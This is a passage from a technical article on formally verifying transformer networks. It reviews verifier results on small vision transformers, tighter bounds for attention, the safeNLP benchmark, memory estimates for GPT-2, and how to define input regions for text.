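The network predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane, using ten time steps with 14 measurements each. It has a single block with two heads, and only the last time step could vary. The encoding still had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. In a test on five inputs, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds per input, and at least two runs reached the one-hour limit. Tighter bounds on sparsemax and a search that starts with small changes and gradually allows larger ones reduced the average to 223 seconds. In a later test on 60 inputs,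 some still took more than an hour.

The modifications did not reduce accuracy on this task. The sparsemax network classified 98.3% of the test data correctly, compared with 98.0% for softmax with the same simplified normalization. But each network was trained with its attention function from the start. None of the language model conversions described earlier replaced softmax, so it is unclear how much retraining a model like GPT-2 would need to recover from that change.

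Size is a more serious obstacle. GPT-2 small has thousands of products even when only the last token varies, and billions over a full context. Verifying the lane departure network, which has only 700 quadratic constraints, took minutes per query.

### What verifiers have proved about vision transformers

The largest body of results concerns small image classifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes two vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team contributed to the competition. One has two layers and the other has three. Each has three attention heads per layer and about 70,000 parameters, well under a thousandth as many as GPT-2 small.

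The team kept the networks shallow and narrow because verifying vision transformers is difficult. They also used batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Batch normalization divides by a number that stays constant after training, so it is affine during verification. The networks classify 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Each query allows every pixel to change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds.

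The benchmark came from the work on GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues tested on four vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads. These networks already used ReLU in their feed-forward layers, as converted transformers do. Training and test-image filtering followed the same pattern as in the feed-forward experiments.

They also ran a version of the search that branched only on ReLU. The table gives the number of images proved robust, and its last row gives the number of images in each test.

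| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT, an earlier transformer verifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN without branching | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Branching on ReLU only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| Branching on every nonlinearity | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 |
| Images tested | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 |

Across the four networks, the number of proofs rose from 22 without branching to 235 with branching on ReLU and 242 with branching on everything. ReLU splits therefore account for nearly all of the gain, even though attention remains curved. This is the best available evidence that ReLU in the feed-forward layers can help verify a transformer.

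The experiment does not show that converting a GELU transformer would help, because it has no matching GELU networks and GenBaB could have branched on GELU too. The result also depends on the small input region, in which pixels change by at most 1/255. Attention scores may move so little there that the relaxation of the products is fairly tight. In a larger region or a deeper network, attention could account for more of the error. Splitting every ReLU would then leave the query undecided, so a search that branches only on ReLU is incomplete for transformers.

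Results on single-layer attention networks for handwritten digits suggest that verification quickly becomes harder as networks grow. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, GenBaB proved 450 images robust on the smallest network, 455 on the medium one and 232 on the largest. Attacks failed on 463, 479 and 482 images respectively, so the share of these images proved robust fell from 97% on the smallest network to 48% on the largest.

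### Tighter bounds for attention

Better relaxations of the products could ease these limits. Earlier verifiers chose the planes around xy that minimise the average gap between the upper and lower plane. Those planes are the best for a single product, but they may not give the best bound on the network's output. Shi and colleagues' verifier can therefore mix the two lower planes given above in any proportion, and it tunes the proportion for each product as α-CROWN tunes the slopes for ReLU. It treats the upper planes in the same way.

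*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods with adjustable planes. One also mixes planes from earlier work, while the other bounds the product with quadratic functions and then takes tangents to those functions. Both methods verified many queries that existing methods could not. Their advantage in tightness grew with the depth of the network, which is encouraging for language models because they are much deeper than the networks in the competition.

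Relaxing each operation separately loosens the bound, and better planes can't entirely prevent this. Separate relaxations add together the worst cases for each product, even though these may occur at different inputs. Ataei instead relaxes a whole attention head at once, which keeps the attention weights linked to the values they multiply. On every head of GPT-2 small, this gave a tighter bound than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

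GPT-2 is far larger than the other transformers in this section, but each of these bounds covers only one head. The region is a set of changes to the head's normalized input vectors. The bound limits the head's direct contribution to the output, but not the effect of that contribution on later blocks. A head contains no GELU, so converting the activation to ReLU would not make its bound easier to compute for a given set of weights.

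### A language benchmark that verifies a small classifier

VNN-COMP also has a text benchmark, safeNLP. It covers two safety problems, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions that a chatbot should handle carefully. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a small ReLU network classifies a 30-dimensional version of that vector. The verifier analyses only the small network.

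That network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. Each query is built from variants of a sentence, made by changing its letters or words or by asking another language model to rephrase it. The input region is the smallest box containing the vectors of all the variants, and the property holds if the classifier gives every point in this box the correct label. The VNN-COMP 2025 report lists 1,080 such queries, with a limit of 20 seconds each.

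A proof covers all the variants used to build the box, but a new paraphrase could have a vector outside the box. The box also contains many points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample might not be a sentence a user could type.

This approach is useful when a small classifier screens the inputs to a larger system. It avoids the difficulty of verifying a transformer because Sentence-BERT produces the vectors before verification begins. Converting Sentence-BERT to ReLU would therefore not help with these queries. The classifier already uses ReLU, and complete verifiers can easily handle its 128 neurons.

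### Memory for GPT-2

Even with tight enough bounds, a verifier would need to fit the problem into memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried to reduce the memory that α,β-CROWN needs on each graphics processor. In their main method, two processors each store half of every weight matrix. The processors assemble a full matrix just before using it and discard it afterwards.

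Dividing the bound calculations among multiple processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with layers at least 4,096 neurons wide, when the bounds were computed without branching. The bounds were identical to those computed on one processor. Another method that divided the calculations nearly halved peak memory, but it used interval bounds for some layers, and on a six-layer digit classifier its bounds differed from the originals by more than 700.

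Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory during branch-and-bound. The six-layer digit classifier's weights take up about 1.5 MB, but the slopes α that the verifier tunes for the ReLUs take up about 1.5 GB, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each of the 4,096 subproblems it processes at once. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on one processor and 1,541 MB on each of two. With 512 subproblems at a time, it was 212 MB and 216 MB.

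These figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-2 small after conversion to ReLU. The digit classifier has six layers of 256 neurons, or 1,536 ReLUs. Its slopes take up about 0.37 MB per subproblem, or about 60 four-byte numbers per ReLU. The verifier needs this many because it keeps different slopes for different quantities it bounds.

Except in the last column, the table assumes that GPT-2 needs the same 60 numbers per ReLU. The last column assumes that the count per ReLU grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs, as it would if the verifier kept separate slopes for bounding each neuron. "One position" means that only the last token varies.

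| Network | ReLUs | Slopes per subproblem | Slopes for 4,096 subproblems | Per subproblem, if the slopes per ReLU also grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 1,536 | 0.37 MB | 1.5 GB | 0.37 MB |
| GPT-2 small, one position | 36,864 | 8.8 MB | 36 GB | 0.2 GB |
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 tokens | 37.7 million | 9 GB | 37 TB | 221 TB |

GPT-2's weights take up only about 0.5 GB. Under the first assumption, a processor with 48 GB of memory, like those in the study, could hold the slopes for 4,096 subproblems when one position varies, but for only five with a full context, which would lose most of the benefit of processing them in parallel. Under the second assumption, the slopes for even one subproblem with a full context would not fit.

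These estimates leave out attention, so they are probably too low. In the same study, the two-layer vision transformer from VNN-COMP has 0.3 MB of weights, but its peak memory was 1,020 MB in a run that explored 78 subproblems. The digit classifier needed 212 MB in a run that explored 6,236.

Stable neurons need no slopes, so storing slopes only for unstable ones could reduce memory use. If only 1% of GPT-2's 37.7 million ReLUs were unstable, the 9 GB per subproblem would fall to 90 MB. Nobody has measured the share of unstable ReLUs in a converted language model. Even 1% would leave 377,000 unstable neurons, far more than in the networks that complete verifiers usually handle.

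Conversion alone is unlikely to make complete verification practical over a full context for a language model the size of GPT-2. Verifying a query in which only the last token varies is more plausible, but it would still need good bounds for attention and normalization across 12 blocks.

### What an input region means for text

Verifying an image classifier on a box makes sense because every point in the box is an image, up to the rounding of pixel values. Text has no such natural region, because a language model first looks up a vector for each token, and most points near that vector do not represent any token. A small box around the vector may contain no other token's vector. In that case, a proof for the box would show that the model tolerates small numerical changes, but it would not cover any other text.

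A box large enough to contain the vectors of two different words also contains points that don't correspond to any word. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 768 entries. If the two words differ in every entry, the box has 2^768 corners, and only two of them are the vectors of the original words. The verifier has to prove the property at every point in the box, so it may fail because of inputs that no user could enter.

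Another option is to list the allowed substitutions, such as synonyms for certain words. Ataei shows that the worst case for a single attention head can then be computed efficiently, even when the number of combinations of substitutions is very large. This result does not extend to a whole model.

When a region contains few enough inputs, running the model on every one is a complete check, and no verifier is needed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so checking every possible replacement for one token takes 50,257 runs. This works equally well with GELU, softmax and layer normalization. Allowing two tokens to change takes 2.5 billion runs, and three would take over 100 trillion. Conversion could therefore be useful only for regions too large to enumerate, where the bounds also have to cover more varied inputs.

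The most ambitious goal would be to verify a model on all texts up to some length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of texts grows exponentially with the length, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. There are about 10^47 possible texts of ten GPT-2 tokens. They argue that practical verification needs a more structured set of inputs, such as all texts that follow a given grammar.

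The property must also be precise. "The model never ranks this token first" fits the usual form of a query because it compares output scores. "The answer is harmless" fits only if another program can classify answers as harmless, and the verifier would then have to analyse that program too. An answer usually has many tokens, and the model generates them one at a time, adding each to the next input, so a proof about a single step does not cover the whole answer.

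Some formal methods avoid these problems by analysing a model's outputs instead of its neurons. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a tree of possible continuations from one prompt. Each step keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%, or until there are a set number of tokens. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability that this tree produces, for example, biased text. If every step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, ten steps keep only 35%, and the analysis omits the rest. Agarwal and colleagues approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine for which many questions have known algorithms. They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. Both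 approaches work with any activation function, so they do not require conversion to ReLU.
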